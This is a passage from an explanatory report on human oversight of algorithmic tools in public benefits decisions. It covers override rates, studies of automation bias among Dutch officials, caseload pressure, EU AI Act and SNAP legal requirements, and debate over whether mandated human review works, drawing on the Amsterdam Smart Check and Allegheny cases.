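Override rates are more useful when the agency separates recommendations to award from recommendations to refuse, then compares caseworkers and groups of applicants. If a caseworker overrides 20% of refusals for applicants with Dutch names and 8% for similar applicants with Moroccan names, the tool may be treating both groups alike while the caseworker's corrections favour one of them. When each caseworker has few cases, such gaps are often due to chance, so they are a reason to read the files before accusing anyone.

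### Advice that fits what staff already think

In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether public employees accept advice selectively. They gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations made no difference to their trust.

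This habit protects people when the officer's intuition is right and the tool is wrong. It also means the tool can do little to correct an officer who is wrong, although correcting such errors was a major reason for buying it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. They found this pattern in the second of three experiments in the Netherlands, which had 904 participants, and it was about as strong for a human expert's advice as for an algorithm's. They did not find it in the third, which had 1,345 civil servants.

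The third experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it, and the earlier result may not apply to civil servants. There is therefore stronger evidence that people follow advice that fits their own judgement than that civil servants follow advice because it fits a stereotype. An agency can check for both by planting cases that are identical except for the applicant's name.

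### Caseload pressure

A pilot in a quiet month is weak evidence of how a tool will perform in a busy one. SNAP and Medicaid will have stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals next year, and an analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center told Axios that states are giving some of the resulting work to AI. States will therefore introduce many tools just as caseloads rise.

Managers may also use the time a tool saves to assign more cases. Suppose a caseworker handles 16 cases a day at 30 minutes each, and a pilot shows that the tool saves ten minutes per case. If the agency raises her quota to 24, she has no spare time for the case that needs a phone call to Dana's employer, and the error rate from the pilot no longer applies. The approval should state the caseload at which the tool passed. The agency can then track how long staff keep files open, how often they open the original documents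 and how often they ask for more information. If these measures fall while staff miss planted errors, the caseload is too high or the staff have stopped checking.

### What the law asks

Under the European Union's AI Act, software is high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must design the software so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. An agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the software and tell applicants that the agency is using it.

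These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act also gives people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is in a different chapter from the oversight duties, so an agency should not assume that both start on the same date. Some tools that only check a finished human decision can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if they profile people, as a fraud score does.

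In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice with reasons and the chance of a hearing before ending their benefits. Under SNAP's rules, a household normally gets at least ten days' notice of a cut and has 90 days to ask for a hearing. If it asks before the cut takes effect, its benefits generally continue until the decision, although it may have to repay them if it loses. Someone refused on a first application has no benefits to keep while appealing, which is one more reason to monitor denials closely.

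"Risk score of 81" would be a poor reason in such a notice, because no SNAP rule makes a household ineligible for having a high score. The letter to Ruth has to state the income the agency counted and the limit that income exceeded, so that she can dispute the $250. If a tool can't supply the fact and the rule, the caseworker has to establish them herself.

Federal law has also long required states to use merit-system personnel, meaning public employees hired under civil-service standards, to certify SNAP households. Software can prepare or check a determination, but one of these employees has to make it. The requirement doesn't ensure that the employee has the time or information to disagree with the tool.

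### Whether mandated human review makes things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies then also cause harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the human who checks it, and blame for the tool's errors shifts to that human.

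Amsterdam gives this argument some support. Smart Check had three human steps, training and work instructions, but the bias was exposed by analysing many cases together. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city and opposed the project, told the reporters that the city had used every responsible-AI tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Buszydlik and colleagues likewise conclude that several major hazards in Rotterdam would have remained even with an interpretable model.

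Defenders of mandated review can reply that people sometimes correct a tool. Call workers in Allegheny County often acted sensibly when their tool's scores were far too low, and removing the workers would have left the software to decide those children's cases. A person can also hear facts that no database contains, and applicants need someone with the power to correct mistakes.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works before a public body approves it. He doesn't propose removing people. His requirement for evidence answers much of the reply, because Allegheny's call workers could check the original records and staff elsewhere may have no comparable source to check. An agency should count human review as a safeguard only to the extent that its own staff catch planted errors under a normal workload. If they catch three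 in ten, the approving body should assume that seven in ten errors will reach applicants.

Decisions made without a tool require the same evidence. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it returned to the screening that its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and, according to Pulitzer Center, postponed it several times.
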